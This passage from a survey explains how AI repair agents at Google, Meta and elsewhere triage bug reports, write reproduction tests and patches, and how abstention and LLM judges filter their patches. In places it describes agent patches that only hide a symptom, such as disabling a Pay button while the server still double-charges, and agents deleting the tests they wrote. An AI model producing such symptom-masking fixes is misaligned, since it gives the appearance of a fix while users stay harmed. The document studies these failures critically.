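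How far a team can trust a match also depends on how common duplicates are. Suppose a program recognizes 90% of duplicates and wrongly flags 5% of new faults as duplicates. At VS Code's duplicate rate, 1,000 reports would include 282 duplicates. The program would flag about 254 of them along with 36 new faults, for a precision of 88%. At HBase's rate, 1,000 reports would include only 20 duplicates. The program would flag 18 of them along with 49 new faults, for a precision of 27%, and a team that trusted the matches could overlook those 49 faults.

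Linking is therefore the safer default. The team can merge the reports later if the fix for the old fault also makes the new report's reproduction test pass. Even a correct merge can lose details that appear only in the new report, such as the second tap, so the agent should copy them to the old report before closing the new one.

### How an old report steers the patch

An old report can also influence the fix, because a repair agent may read it before looking for the faulty code. In an example from Patil and colleagues, a Firefox user presses a login button and nothing happens. Their program retrieved three similar reports. From these, a language model concluded that the code that responds to the click was probably missing or broken, and recommended checking it. This is a sensible first guess, but it is based on what went wrong in the old cases, and the example doesn't include a check against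 the actual cause. The model could have written the same explanation if the login server had stopped responding.

*SWE-Exp* (2025) reuses lessons from earlier repairs. Its prompt instructs the model to compare the new report with a past one, adapt the old lesson, name the most likely place in the code to start, and give as much detail as possible. The answer has only one field, for the adapted lesson, so the model has no separate way to reject the old report as irrelevant at this step.

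If the match is wrong, such instructions could send the shop's agent to the wrong code. For example, if the agent matches the first customer's double charge to an old report about the order history page, it may change that page to hide repeated payments. The customer would see one charge in the app, but the shop would still have taken her money twice. Even a correct match can mislead the agent. The old gift-card fix made a screen ignore a second tap, and an agent that copies it will disable the Pay button and leave the server unchanged.

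Past fixes can also prevent shallow patches. In a single example chosen to illustrate the system in *MemGovern* (2026), an agent without any history worked around an error in a way that broke the rules other code relied on. With a record of how people had handled similar problems, it wrote a correct fix. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) provides a broader test, using 376 tasks linked to earlier ones in GitHub records. When the retrieval and summaries were accurate, past experience improved the fixes and reduced running time and cost, and it helped most on harder tasks.

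Past fixes are often hard to reuse because they are recorded together with other work. One pull request may repair three failures, undo a failed attempt and rename a file. *RETRACE* (Muna, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) separates these changes for CI failures, where the input is a log and not a person's report. It works backward from the final patch and forward through the commits to match each failure with the changes that fixed it. It then stores each repair in three forms, from the exact code change to a general pattern that could apply in another project.

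They tested it on a collection of 565 repairs. On its first attempt, one agent fixed 19.6% of the failures without any history, 31.9% with the separated repairs, and 18.4% when it reused old repair plans directly.

The system also checks each retrieved repair against the current failure log and code before the agent sees it. For the double charge, a similar check could start with the payment company's records. If they list two payments, the old report about the order history page describes a different fault, and the agent can rule it out before reading any code.

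## Reproducing the bug and writing a patch

After triaging a bug report and searching for related ones, the agent has to find the fault and change the code. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Meta's Engineering Agent does this for bugs that arrive as failing tests.

### Inside the repair loop

Much of the work happens before the language model starts. When a test fails on merged code at Meta, a rule-based bot files a task with the error message and stack trace. It uses past results to screen out flaky tests. It also tries to find the change that broke the test by bisection, testing older versions of the code and halving the range of suspect changes each time. The bot then assigns the task to an owner. The agent therefore starts with a stack trace, a test it can run and usually a suspect change, none of which the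 shopping customer's message provides.

The prompt gives the model the details of the failure and instructs it to solve the problem on its own, enter one command at a time, wait for the result, and try something else if a command fails. The agent has 15 tools but no direct access to a command line. Seven tools search for files or code, three display files and directories, and two fetch the details of a task or an earlier code change. The other three edit a file, run the relevant tests and end the run.

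Software called a harness runs the model's commands and records every note, command and output in a history called the trajectory. The model receives this history before each step, so a stack trace or a wrong guess from step 3 can still influence step 12.

Suppose the shop already has a test for the double charge. The model runs it, and the output shows two charges instead of the expected one. It searches for the function that charges cards, opens the file, and finds that the server never checks for an earlier payment. It requests an edit, runs the test again, and gets back "All tests passed". If the test had still failed, the new error message would have been added to the history and the model would have tried again.

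The run ends when the model calls the exit tool with a summary of its work or reaches a limit on time or steps. Calling exit doesn't prove that the patch works, so Meta runs further checks on it, including an LLM judge, before an engineer sees it.

### How the model writes an edit

The main model describes the change in plain English, and the edit tool passes the description to a second model, which writes the code. The second model also receives the file and a summary of the run so far, but it has no tools. It must write the change in a format that software can apply automatically.

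Maddila and colleagues compared three patch formats. A unified diff, the standard format in the version control program Git, marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus, under headers that give line numbers. A line diff lists only the changed lines and their numbers. The search-and-replace format gives a piece of existing code, which must appear only once in the file, and then its replacement.

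The comparison used 210 tasks based on past fixes for failing tests. The model received the right file and detailed instructions that another model had written from the human fix. Llama-405B, a public model from Meta, made the failing test pass in 53% of tasks with search-and-replace, 30% with unified diffs and 26% with line diffs. Maddila and colleagues found that models invented line numbers in unified diffs and lost track of them in longer line diffs. Search-and-replace needs no line numbers and looks more like the ordinary code in a model's training data.

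Meta trained a Llama model about a sixth of the size further on search-and-replace edits. It scored 51%, and Meta chose it for the agent. These models date from 2024 to 2025, and newer ones may handle line numbers better. Even with the best format, the right file and step-by-step instructions, Llama-405B failed on 47% of tasks.

### What feedback adds

Maddila and colleagues tested the whole agent on 123 real test failures in 15 programming languages. They varied the feedback the agent received while working. One kind of feedback was static analysis, which looks for errors in code without running it, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. They counted a failure as solved if the test then passed.

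| Feedback during the run | Solved on first try | Solved within five tries | Typical steps | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 46.3% | 6.8 | 0.0% |
| Static analysis | 34.1% | 49.0% | 8.4 | 0.0% |
| Test results | 43.9% | 61.0% | 12.2 | 1.0% |
| Both | 42.3% | 58.5% | 11.8 | 0.2% |

Test results helped most, raising the number solved on the first try from 35 to 54. Adding static analysis to test results lowered it to 52, which could easily be chance. Meta chose the version with both for production because fewer runs hit errors (0.2% instead of 1.0%), though on a set this small the difference is only a few runs.

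Five tries without feedback fixed slightly more failures than one try with test results (46.3% against 43.9%). But they took about 34 steps instead of 12, and someone would still need the test to tell which of the five patches worked.

The set included only failures that a person had fixed by changing the main code, not the tests. The agent's job is harder in practice because nobody knows in advance whether the code or the test is wrong when a new failure appears.

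Bugs reported by humans are even harder for agents to fix. Rondon and colleagues gave Google's repair agent, Passerine, 20 attempts at each bug. It produced at least one plausible patch for 73% of machine-reported bugs and 25.6% of human-reported ones. The researchers read the patches and found one equivalent to the human fix for 43% of the machine-reported bugs and 17.9% of the human-reported ones.

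### Finding the faulty code

With a human-written report, the agent must first work out which files to change, a task called bug localization. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, ran a newer version of Passerine on 120 human-reported bugs at Google. Depending on its instructions, the agent edited at least one of the files in the human fix in 31% to 42% of runs, but some of those files were tests. When its task included writing a fix, it edited the right non-test file in 22% to 25% of runs. In many of the remaining runs, the agent probably never located the fault, although a patch in a different file can sometimes be correct.

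Older localization programs rank every file by how closely it matches the report. Some use keyword methods such as BM25, which need no training. Others learn from past reports linked to the files that developers changed, but a young project may not have such reports. Rao and Chimalakonda (2026) found only 122 of them for xarray, a Python data library.

They tested whether bugs from other projects could fill the gap, using human-written reports from 13 open-source Python projects in 63 pairings. For each pairing, they trained a program on one project's bugs plus about 20% of the other's, and compared it with the same program trained on that 20% alone. The extra bugs improved the program TRANP-CNN's ranking in 81% of pairings and worsened it in 9.5%. For another program, BLAZE, they improved the ranking in 60% and worsened it in 30%. The pairings that helped often differed between programs,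 so a team would have to test the program it plans to use.

Agents don't need this training because their language models have already learned from large amounts of code. But Rao and Chimalakonda point out that researchers who test agents don't report how well the agents rank files, so nobody can yet compare the two approaches directly.

### Writing a test that fails

A model can summarize a report fluently and still misunderstand it. To write a reproduction test, it has to state exactly what to do and what should happen. If the test passes on the unfixed code, the agent has misread the report or missed a condition that triggers the bug. If the test fails with two charges for one order, as the customer described, the agent has at least reproduced her problem. This is the best evidence available before a fix exists, provided that a person or a program checks why the test failed, since it could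 also fail for an unrelated reason, such as the simulated shop having no products to buy.

*Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* compares two ways to write a test that reproduces a reported bug. LIBRO, an earlier program, gives a language model the bug report and asks for a test many times. It keeps the tests that compile and fail on the buggy code. It cannot repair tests that don't build, and build failures were its most common problem at Google.

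Google's own agent works in a loop like Meta's. It has the same five tools as Google's repair agent but may edit only test files. One Gemini model plans each step, and another, trained further on Google's code, writes the test. The agent must run a test before it can finish. After each run it sees whether the test passed, failed or broke before starting, and it can correct a broken test.

The researchers tried both programs on 80 human-reported bugs, with 50 attempts per bug for LIBRO and 20 for the agent. The agent wrote at least one failing test for 85% of the bugs, but wrote one that also passed after the human fix for only 28%. LIBRO's figures were 41% and 10%. So for most bugs, every failing test the agent wrote was wrong. Both programs also received the files that the human fix changed, which an agent handling a new report would have to find for itself.

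Other systems change the order of the work. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a method called AssertFlip, which first writes a test that passes by expecting the wrong behavior, such as two charges, and then reverses the expectation. This avoids mistaking a broken test for a successful reproduction. The agent in *Echo* (Fei, Pan and Sarro, 2026) writes possible patches as well as the test, then checks whether the test stops failing on the patched code.

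Many generated tests are still wrong. *REAgent* (2026) reports that, across three public collections of bugs, 13% of tests were correct when a model wrote them without extra guidance. Its method, which uses several rounds of revision, raised this to between 23% and 46%. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) attributes most failures to badly written tests or missing knowledge of a software library, and few to complex logic. A clearer bug report would prevent some of these failures. Results on public projects may also overstate performance at companies, since *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) found a company's private code difficult for its test generator.

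### Which tests help the repair

The Google researchers gave Passerine a correct generated test for each of the 23 bugs that had one. With the tests, it found plausible patches for 17 of these bugs, compared with 13 without them. It found plausible patches for six bugs only with the test and for two only without it. This is close to a best case, because the researchers used the human fix to identify the correct tests.

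Wrong tests can still help if there are enough of them. When Passerine had written 20 patches for a bug without seeing any generated tests, the researchers ranked the patches by how many of the bug's failing tests each one passed. The top-ranked patch was plausible in 70% of cases.

A test can also fail on the bug, pass on the correct fix, and still be too weak to guide a repair. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measures this with human-written reports from open-source Python projects. The researchers had a model write wrong variants of each correct fix, such as ones that hide the symptom or handle only the reported input. They called a generated test misaligned if it rejected the correct fix, lax if it accepted many wrong variants that the developers' test rejected, and rigorous if it accepted few.

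The first section's test for the double charge, with two taps a fifth of a second apart, would probably count as lax, because the patch that only disables the button passes it. A rigorous test would also resend the payment request ten seconds later. A misaligned test might require an error message after the second tap, so a correct server fix that shows the first receipt again would fail.

The researchers then gave the tests to a repair agent running GPT-5-mini.

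| Kind of test | Cases | Fixed without the test | Fixed with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

All of the benefit came from rigorous tests. The harm from misaligned tests is less certain, because it amounts to about 17 cases and the agent ran only once with each test. A team can't sort its tests this way for a new bug, because doing so requires the correct fix.

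### Writing the test and the patch together

Code owners reviewing Passerine's patches at Google strongly preferred ones that came with a reproduction test, so Cheng and colleagues studied whether one agent could write both the patch and the test in the same run. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and allowed 20 runs of up to 25 steps for each of the 120 human-reported bugs.

When asked for both a patch and a test, the agent wrote plausible patches for about as many bugs as when it wrote only a patch, and correct tests for about as many as when it wrote only a test. It did slightly better when free to choose the order than when told to start with the test or the patch, but the difference may be due to chance. When free to choose, it edited a test first in only about a quarter of the runs in which it edited anything.

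When the agent chose the order, 18% of all its patches were plausible, compared with 44% of those whose own test failed before the change and passed after it. Such a test is therefore a useful sign, but more than half of the patches that had one were still wrong.

The test and the patch can share a mistake, such as the same misreading of the bug report. In the open-source experiments in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, the test and the patch were both wrong for 19.9% of bugs. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 10.6%.

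The same paper proposes CoHarden, a system that must write a test before changing the main code. After writing a patch, it creates faulty variants of that patch and tightens the test to reject them. It fixed 69.4% of the bugs, 8 percentage points more than an agent with the same model that wrote a test and a patch without these steps. Tightening the test probably matters more than writing it first, since telling Google's agent to write the test first made little difference to its share of plausible patches.

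The most common failure in Google's study was a patch with no test. Usually the agent had written a test and then deleted it. In 77% of those cases it had treated the test as temporary, and in the rest it couldn't get the test to work. Clearer instructions might prevent many of these deletions.

Some evidence suggests that writing tests does little to help agents solve more reports. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on 500 human-written reports from open-source Python projects. GPT-5.2 created a test file for 2.4% of the reports and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Models also differ in other ways, so Chen and colleagues changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. This changed the number of reports each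 model solved by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

These results are compatible with the benefit of rigorous tests. Averaged over all the rigorous, lax and misaligned tests in the earlier table, the gain is about 2 percentage points, or 10 reports in 500, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. The agents' test files also contained more commands that print values than checks that can fail, so the agents were often using the files to see what the code did. A reviewer may still want a test with the patch, even if writing it didn't help the agent find the fix.

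### What makes a report useful to an agent

In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a report help an agent most. They labelled the contents of 441 human-written reports from open-source Python projects and ran an agent on each report three times with each of three models. Their analysis controlled for bug difficulty, report length and the size of the human fix.

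Suggested fixes had the strongest link with success. The odds of a successful repair were about 4 times as high when the report suggested a code change, and 3.2 times as high when it described a fix in words. If the agent would otherwise fix a bug half the time, odds 3.2 times as high mean a success rate of about 76%. The agent also succeeded more often when reports named the faulty area or gave steps to reproduce the bug, but these differences were not statistically significant. It succeeded less often with longer reports and those with links to other material, perhaps because they described more complicated bugs.

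Bruno and colleagues then took 65 reports that contained every main kind of information, removed parts of them and ran the agents again. Removing suggested fixes lowered the odds of success by 35%, and removing both the suggested fixes and the bug's location lowered them by 58%. Removing the reproduction steps and expected behavior had no clear effect while the other information remained.

Reproduction steps may still be useful. About 85% of the 441 reports included them, so there were few reports without them to compare. In the second experiment, the agents could still read what had gone wrong and a proposed fix. A person who can suggest a good fix has usually diagnosed the bug already, which leaves the agent less to do.

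The shopping customer can't suggest a fix, but she can mention the second tap if someone asks. An engineer doing triage could then add that the server should refuse a second payment for the same order. The study didn't test wrong suggestions, which could mislead an agent much as an old fix that doesn't suit the new bug can.

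## Automatic filters between the agent and the engineer

A repair agent writes patches faster than engineers can read them, and most of its patches for human-written reports are wrong. When Cambronero and colleagues ran Google's agent on 174 such reports, a single attempt had an 11.29% chance of fixing the bug. An engineer who read one patch per bug would read about nine for every correct one. If each took 20 minutes, that would be three hours of reading per fix, and an engineer who knows the code could probably fix many of the bugs in that time. Engineers also lose trust in an agent that shows them bad patches, which is one reason Maddila and colleagues give for Meta's filter.

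A company can save engineers' time by discarding most patches before anyone sees them, although it will also discard some correct ones. Google uses two filters. Abstention skips bugs that the agent will probably fail to fix, and patch validation rejects finished patches that look wrong. Many coding agents have used neither. According to *Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2025), existing tools wrote a patch for every bug report, however vague.

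### Deciding which bugs to try

Abstention makes sense because agents fail to fix some bugs however often they try. Most of Google's 174 bugs had a success rate between 0% and 15% over 20 attempts. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found a similar pattern on public code, where repeated attempts at the same issue mostly had the same result. Issues that were easier for one agent also tended to be easier for another. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that unchanging features of a task can predict whether an agent will succeed, but some of those features come from the known fix, which isn't available when a new report arrives.

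Google's abstention step uses only the bug report. A language model receives a prompt that lists the agent's tools and its limit of 25 steps, and must answer with one word, "success" or "failure". The score is the probability the model assigns to "success", and the agent tries the bug if the score is at least 0.5. The step takes little compute because the model can't look at the code.

A second version of the prompt adds five criteria for identifying bugs that the agent can probably fix. Four of the researchers developed the criteria by reading 50 other human-written reports and judging how hard each bug would be to fix. The table applies the criteria to the shopping customer's message.

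| Criterion | What it asks of the report | "You charged me twice for one order" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear problem and action | It describes the wrong behavior, and the required change is well understood | The problem is clear, but the change is not |
| Precise code location | It names the file, line, function or setting, or makes them easy to find | No |
| Simple, local fix | The fix is probably small and in one place | Impossible to tell |
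| Reproduction and context | An engineer can reliably reproduce the bug from it | No, because it omits the second tap |
| Self-contained | It requires little outside lookup or guesswork | No |

Her message would probably get a low score, so the agent would skip a bug that costs customers money. The score estimates how easy a bug is to fix but not how much the fix is worth.

With the five criteria, abstention kept 39 of the 174 bugs and raised first-attempt success to about 21%, compared with 16.8% without the criteria. Many of the skipped bugs were fixable. The agent had fixed 47 of the 174 at least once in 20 attempts, but the paper's percentages imply that abstention kept only about 17 of those 47, along with about 21 of the other 127.

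Reports that passed the filter averaged 1,239 characters and 5.3 words that looked like code names, compared with 772 characters and 3.0 such words for the rest. An engineer who adds the name of the payment function during triage may therefore get the double-charge report through. All 174 bugs in the test needed a code change, so the test didn't cover reports that don't, which the paper assumes someone has already removed.

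### Checking a finished patch

Google first validates patches with ordinary software, which builds the changed code and runs the tests that depend directly on the edited files. It skips tests that depend on them indirectly because there can be too many, so a patch that breaks more distant code may get through. If the bug came with a reproduction test, the system runs that test instead. A simple rule then drops any patch from a run whose last test command failed.

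Next, a language model writes a fix specification, a list of what a correct fix should do. It reads the bug report and the original versions of the files that the agent edited, but not the patch or the human fix. For the double charge, a good specification would require the server to refuse a second payment for the same order and still accept payments for new orders.

An LLM judge then reads the report, the patch, the specification and the results of any tests the agent ran. It answers whether the patch fixes the bug and explains why. If the answer is no, the patch gets a confidence score of 0. If the answer is yes, the score comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its own answer:

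score = exp(average of log p over all tokens in the answer)

The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 scores the cube root of 0.27, or about 0.65. The score measures how predictable the answer's wording was, not the chance that the patch is correct. Cambronero and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a true probability, but they found it useful for ranking patches.

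The judge's yes-or-no answers let through too many wrong patches. Of the patches that passed the build and test checks, 19% were correct, and of those the judge accepted, 30% were. The researchers therefore ranked patches by score and tried percentile cut-offs. A cut at the 75th percentile keeps the highest-scoring quarter, and a cut at the 90th keeps the top tenth. A team can match the cut to the number of patches it has time to read, but it needs a batch of patches to rank.

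The specification helped the judge considerably. When the judge had the specification and answered yes or no, it rejected 58% of the wrong patches that reached it. When it instead read a record of the agent's whole run, without the specification, it rejected only 7%. One likely reason is that the record includes the agent's explanation of why its patch works.

Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the patches, specifications and verdicts, and the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash made the abstention decisions. Google has since released newer models, which would probably improve every stage.

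Several patches for the same bug may survive these checks. Cheng and colleagues describe how Google's deployed system chooses one. It groups patches that make the same change, ignoring differences in names and spacing, and takes a patch from the largest group. It breaks ties in favor of shorter patches. On 120 human-reported bugs, without abstention, 30% of the selected patches were plausible. The system selected a plausible patch for 81% of the bugs that had one.

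This kind of voting works only if correct patches match each other more often than wrong ones do. If nine of 20 attempts to fix the double charge disable the button and four make the server reject a second payment, voting selects the button patch, even if the server patch is the correct one.

Voting also favored patches without tests. The agent's tests varied more than its fixes, so identical fixes with different tests went into separate groups, which split their votes. Cheng and colleagues tried grouping patches by the fix alone and then preferring a patch with a test. This raised the share of selected patches that had both a plausible fix and a correct reproduction test from 8% to 16%, but the system selected a plausible fix for 76% of the fixable bugs instead of 81%.

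### Measuring success after filtering

Pass@k covers every bug, including those for which engineers see no patch. Cambronero and colleagues define another measure, filtered success@k, which covers only the bugs and patches that remain:

filtered success@k = average over remaining bugs of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of patches left for a bug, c is how many of them are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k patches picked at random are all wrong.

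Suppose the agent writes 20 patches for the double charge, of which 3 are correct, and the filter leaves 5, of which 2 are correct. An engineer who reads one patch has a 15% chance of seeing a correct one before filtering and a 40% chance afterwards. If the engineer reads two, the chance rises from 28% to 70% (1 − C(3, 2)/C(5, 2) = 0.7).

The average excludes bugs with no patches left, so a filter that showed one correct patch for one bug and nothing for the other 173 would score 100%. The score is informative only alongside the number of bugs that still have patches.

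### Less noise, fewer fixes

The next table follows the 174 human-written reports through Google's filters. It assumes an engineer reads one patch for each remaining bug, picked at random from the patches that pass the filters. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Filter | Bugs remaining | Filtered success@1 | Correct patches shown | Patches read per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
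| None | 174 | 11.29% | about 20 | 8.9 |
| Abstention | 39 | about 21% | about 8 | 4.7 |
| Abstention, then the judge's yes or no | 33 | 29% | about 10 | 3.4 |
| Abstention, then the 75th-percentile cut | 25 | 35% | about 9 | 2.9 |
| Abstention, then the 90th-percentile cut | 12 | 53% | about 6 | 1.9 |

The strictest setting reduces the number of patches an engineer reads per correct patch from about nine to two, but it discards two thirds of the correct patches. The 53% is a rough estimate because only 12 bugs are left, so one more success or failure would change it by about 8 percentage points.

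The number of correct patches seems to rise from 8 to 10 when the judge is added. Runs that ended without a patch probably explain most of this increase. These runs count as failures in the first two rows, and the paper's success rate after abstention alone is about 24% when they are excluded.

Some of these steps discard a larger share of correct patches than others. Abstention removes 135 patches, including 11 or 12 correct ones, so engineers would have had to read about 12 patches to find each correct one. Moving from the 75th to the 90th percentile removes only 13 more patches, but two or three of them are correct, so engineers would have had to read only five or six to find each correct one. A team willing to read six patches to find a correct one should therefore stop at the 75th percentile.

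In a separate measurement without abstention, the judge's yes-or-no answer let a single correct patch through 54% of the time. A cutoff at the 75th percentile let it through 36% of the time, and a cutoff at the 90th percentile 16%.

Abstention is useful even though the judge also reads the bug report. The judge's yes-or-no answers alone gave a success rate of 16%, compared with 29% after abstention. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to answer yes when it is shown a patch, whereas the abstention score depends only on the quality of the report.

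The best cut-off also varies from bug to bug. An appendix to the paper outlines the costs without testing them. Let V be the value of fixing the bug, C the cost of leaving it, H the cost of having an engineer read a patch, and p the chance that the patch is correct. Showing the patch is worth pV − (1 − p)C − H on average, and showing nothing is worth −C. Showing it is therefore the better choice when

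p > H / (V + C)

Suppose reading a patch costs $50. If V + C is $200 for a misaligned logo, a patch should have at least a 25% chance of being correct before an engineer sees it. If V + C is $20,000 for the double charge, 0.25% is enough. A company could therefore use the severity rating from triage to set a lower threshold for serious bugs. The formula leaves out the loss of trust from bad patches and the damage if an engineer merges one, and both are reasons to set the threshold higher.

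### Filtering patches for machine-written reports

Google also tested validation on 198 null pointer reports from a live deployment. These reports have a stack trace but often no test. Code owners decided whether each patch was acceptable, and the researchers assessed the patches that owners hadn't seen. After the build and test checks, first-attempt success was 38%. The judge's yes-or-no answers barely changed this, but the 75th-percentile cutoff raised it to 46% and the 90th-percentile cutoff raised it to 62%.

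The other 50 machine-written reports came from sanitizers, and each had a reproduction test. Half of the first patches that passed the test were acceptable. At the 90th percentile, the judge raised this share to 62% with a specification and 65% without one. Reading more patches worked better, since an engineer who read four that had passed the test would find an acceptable one for 74% of the bugs.

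For data races, in which two parts of a program change the same data at once, the judge made the results slightly worse. Filtering with the reproduction test alone made success 3.11 times as likely as with no filter. Adding the judge lowered this to between 2.43 and 3.04 times, depending on the cut-off. There were only 17 data races, so the difference may be due to chance.

Cambronero and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A patch can stop a race by adding a lock, which makes one part of the program wait until another has finished. The test passes, and the judge detects that the race is gone. But the lock may cover too much code and slow the program down, so an engineer at Google would reject the patch. More generally, a good reproduction test removes the obviously wrong patches and leaves the judge with those that are hard to tell apart.

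### Meta's judge for failing tests

Meta's agent starts from a failing test, so it can already check whether a patch makes the test pass. The judge, a small model based on Llama, is meant to reject patches that pass in a way engineers dislike, for example by using an outdated library or making needless style changes. Its prompt includes ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones, and it must give a reason for its answer. Unlike Google's judge, it is given only the patch to assess and doesn't compare it with a description of the bug.

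Maddila and colleagues tested the judge on 244 of the agent's patches, of which engineers had labelled 57 acceptable and 187 unacceptable. The paper's text and results table contradict each other. According to the text, the judge rejected 72 bad patches and 11 good ones, but the table lists the same percentages for the opposite classes.

| Measure | According to the text | According to the paper's table |
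|---|---|---|
| Rejected patches that were bad | 87% (72 of 83) | 29% |
| Bad patches that the judge rejected | 38.5% (72 of 187) | 81% |
| Patches let through that were good | 29% (46 of 161) | 87% |
| Good patches that the judge let through | 81% (46 of 57) | 38.5% |

If the text is right, the judge seldom rejects a good patch but lets through most of the bad ones, so the share of good patches rises only from 23% to 29%. If the table is right, engineers see mostly good patches, but the judge rejects more than 60% of the good ones. The text fits the engineers' labels, while the table fits only if those labels are also reversed, with 187 good patches and 57 bad. The text is therefore more likely to be correct, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

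Simple rules can remove some of the noise that a judge would miss. Meta sampled 100 of its engineers' comments on the agent's patches, and 47 concerned tests that were flaky or that someone had already fixed. Meta responded by rerunning each test before the agent starts and holding back a patch if an engineer has already attached a change to the task. It also added a check for patches that mostly undo the change that broke the test. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes similar rules in FlowAgent, Google's agent for failing tests in unmerged changes.

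### Mistakes that the agent and the judge share

If the model misunderstands a bug, its specification will be wrong too. In one of Google's human-written reports, an app showed whole amounts of money with unnecessary decimals after a customer applied reward points. The human fix changed the format only where needed, but the agent's patch changed it everywhere. The specification didn't limit the change either, and the judge accepted the patch with a score of 0.63, high enough for the top tenth.

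In another case, a program had to recognize certain test results and give them a different link. The agent guessed from existing test files which data field identified these results, and guessed wrong. The specification named the same wrong field, so the judge found that the patch met the requirements and scored it 0.60. A correct patch shown as an example in the paper scored 0.65, only slightly more than the patches in these two cases.

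Part of the problem is that the specification depends on the agent's search, because the model that writes it sees only the files the agent chose to edit. If the agent edits only the shopping app's payment screen, the specification will probably describe how the button should behave, and a patch that disables the button will meet every requirement. Neither the specification nor the judge is likely to mention the server.

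Google also used the same model to write and judge the patches, and a different model might notice different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2% in the errors they found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%.

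The second model may just have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. The errors were also planted, so they may differ from the mistakes agents make in patches. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, tested mostly on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that using a different model has limited benefit. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

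Judges can also be too harsh. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, claiming that it fails to meet its requirements. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every judge it tested underrated code written by people, and that the judges tended to overrate code written by models. A team that tests its judge only on human patches could therefore underestimate how many of its agent's wrong patches the judge will accept.

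Newer models still accept many wrong patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that agents had written for human-written reports about Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the original tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The models could read the code and write and run their own tests.

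The three models accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong patches at the low effort setting and 45% to 51% at the high setting. Across all settings, they rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews. A review by the largest model cost about 9 cents on average, so a company could afford one for every patch, but it would still need other checks.

These figures may make the models look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require the behavior that the stricter test checks, so accepting the patch could be reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses this kind of review.

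People disagree about which patches are correct, as they do about which reports are valid. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on only 62.4% of the patches.

A filter can also get worse when the agent changes. Wu and colleagues cite a test of nine patch checkers on 1,988 plausible patches, 83 of them correct, from the repair program PraPR. Checkers that compared patches for similarity or had learned from earlier patches did worse on this new set. A company that gives its agent a new model should test its filter again on newly labelled patches. A percentile cut-off adapts if all the scores rise or fall, but it always keeps the top tenth, even if every patch in the batch is wrong.

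## What became of the fixes agents proposed

Engineers still turn down many of the patches that pass the filters. Google, Meta and Microsoft have published counts of what their engineers did with an agent's patches. Google's and Meta's agents start from failing tests, and Microsoft's starts from tasks that its engineers picked. Cloudflare has described agents that handle bug reports from the public.

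### Google: failing tests in unmerged changes

FlowAgent, which Google has run across the company since October 2025, works on bugs in newly edited code. When a developer finishes a set of edits, which Google calls a change, the CI system runs every test that depends on the edited code. If a test fails, FlowAgent tries to fix the failure before the change joins the shared code. It has to work quickly because the developer is often about to fix the failure too. In September 2025, Ziftci and colleagues measured how long developers took to edit their change after a failure notice, and found that a quarter did so within 7 minutes and half within 27.

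FlowAgent first skips failures that it probably can't or shouldn't fix. It ignores changes that don't compile, tests that already fail in the shared code, and tests that have been flaky before. It also ignores changes written by automated tools, changes of more than 100 files or 1,000 lines, and failures involving images or other binary files. It doesn't start if the developer has already edited the change.

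A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, trained further on Google's code, reads the change and the test logs and enters a repair loop. It has up to 30 minutes and 100 tool calls. Afterwards, ordinary software confirms that the tests pass. If the developer has edited or submitted the change in the meantime, FlowAgent discards the fix. Otherwise, it posts the fix and a short explanation of the cause next to the failure notice. The developer can preview and apply the fix in the code review tool or the editor.

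| Stage | Changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 | |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30.4% |
| FlowAgent found a fix | 421,818 | 53.9% |
| FlowAgent showed the fix | 295,508 | 70.1% |
| A developer previewed it | 65,069 | 22.0% |
| A developer applied it | 28,554 | 43.9% |

Developers applied about 9.7% of the fixes FlowAgent offered them. Yet before the launch, three experienced developers had examined its fixes for 195 random test failures from 37 teams and judged 131 (67.18%) correct.

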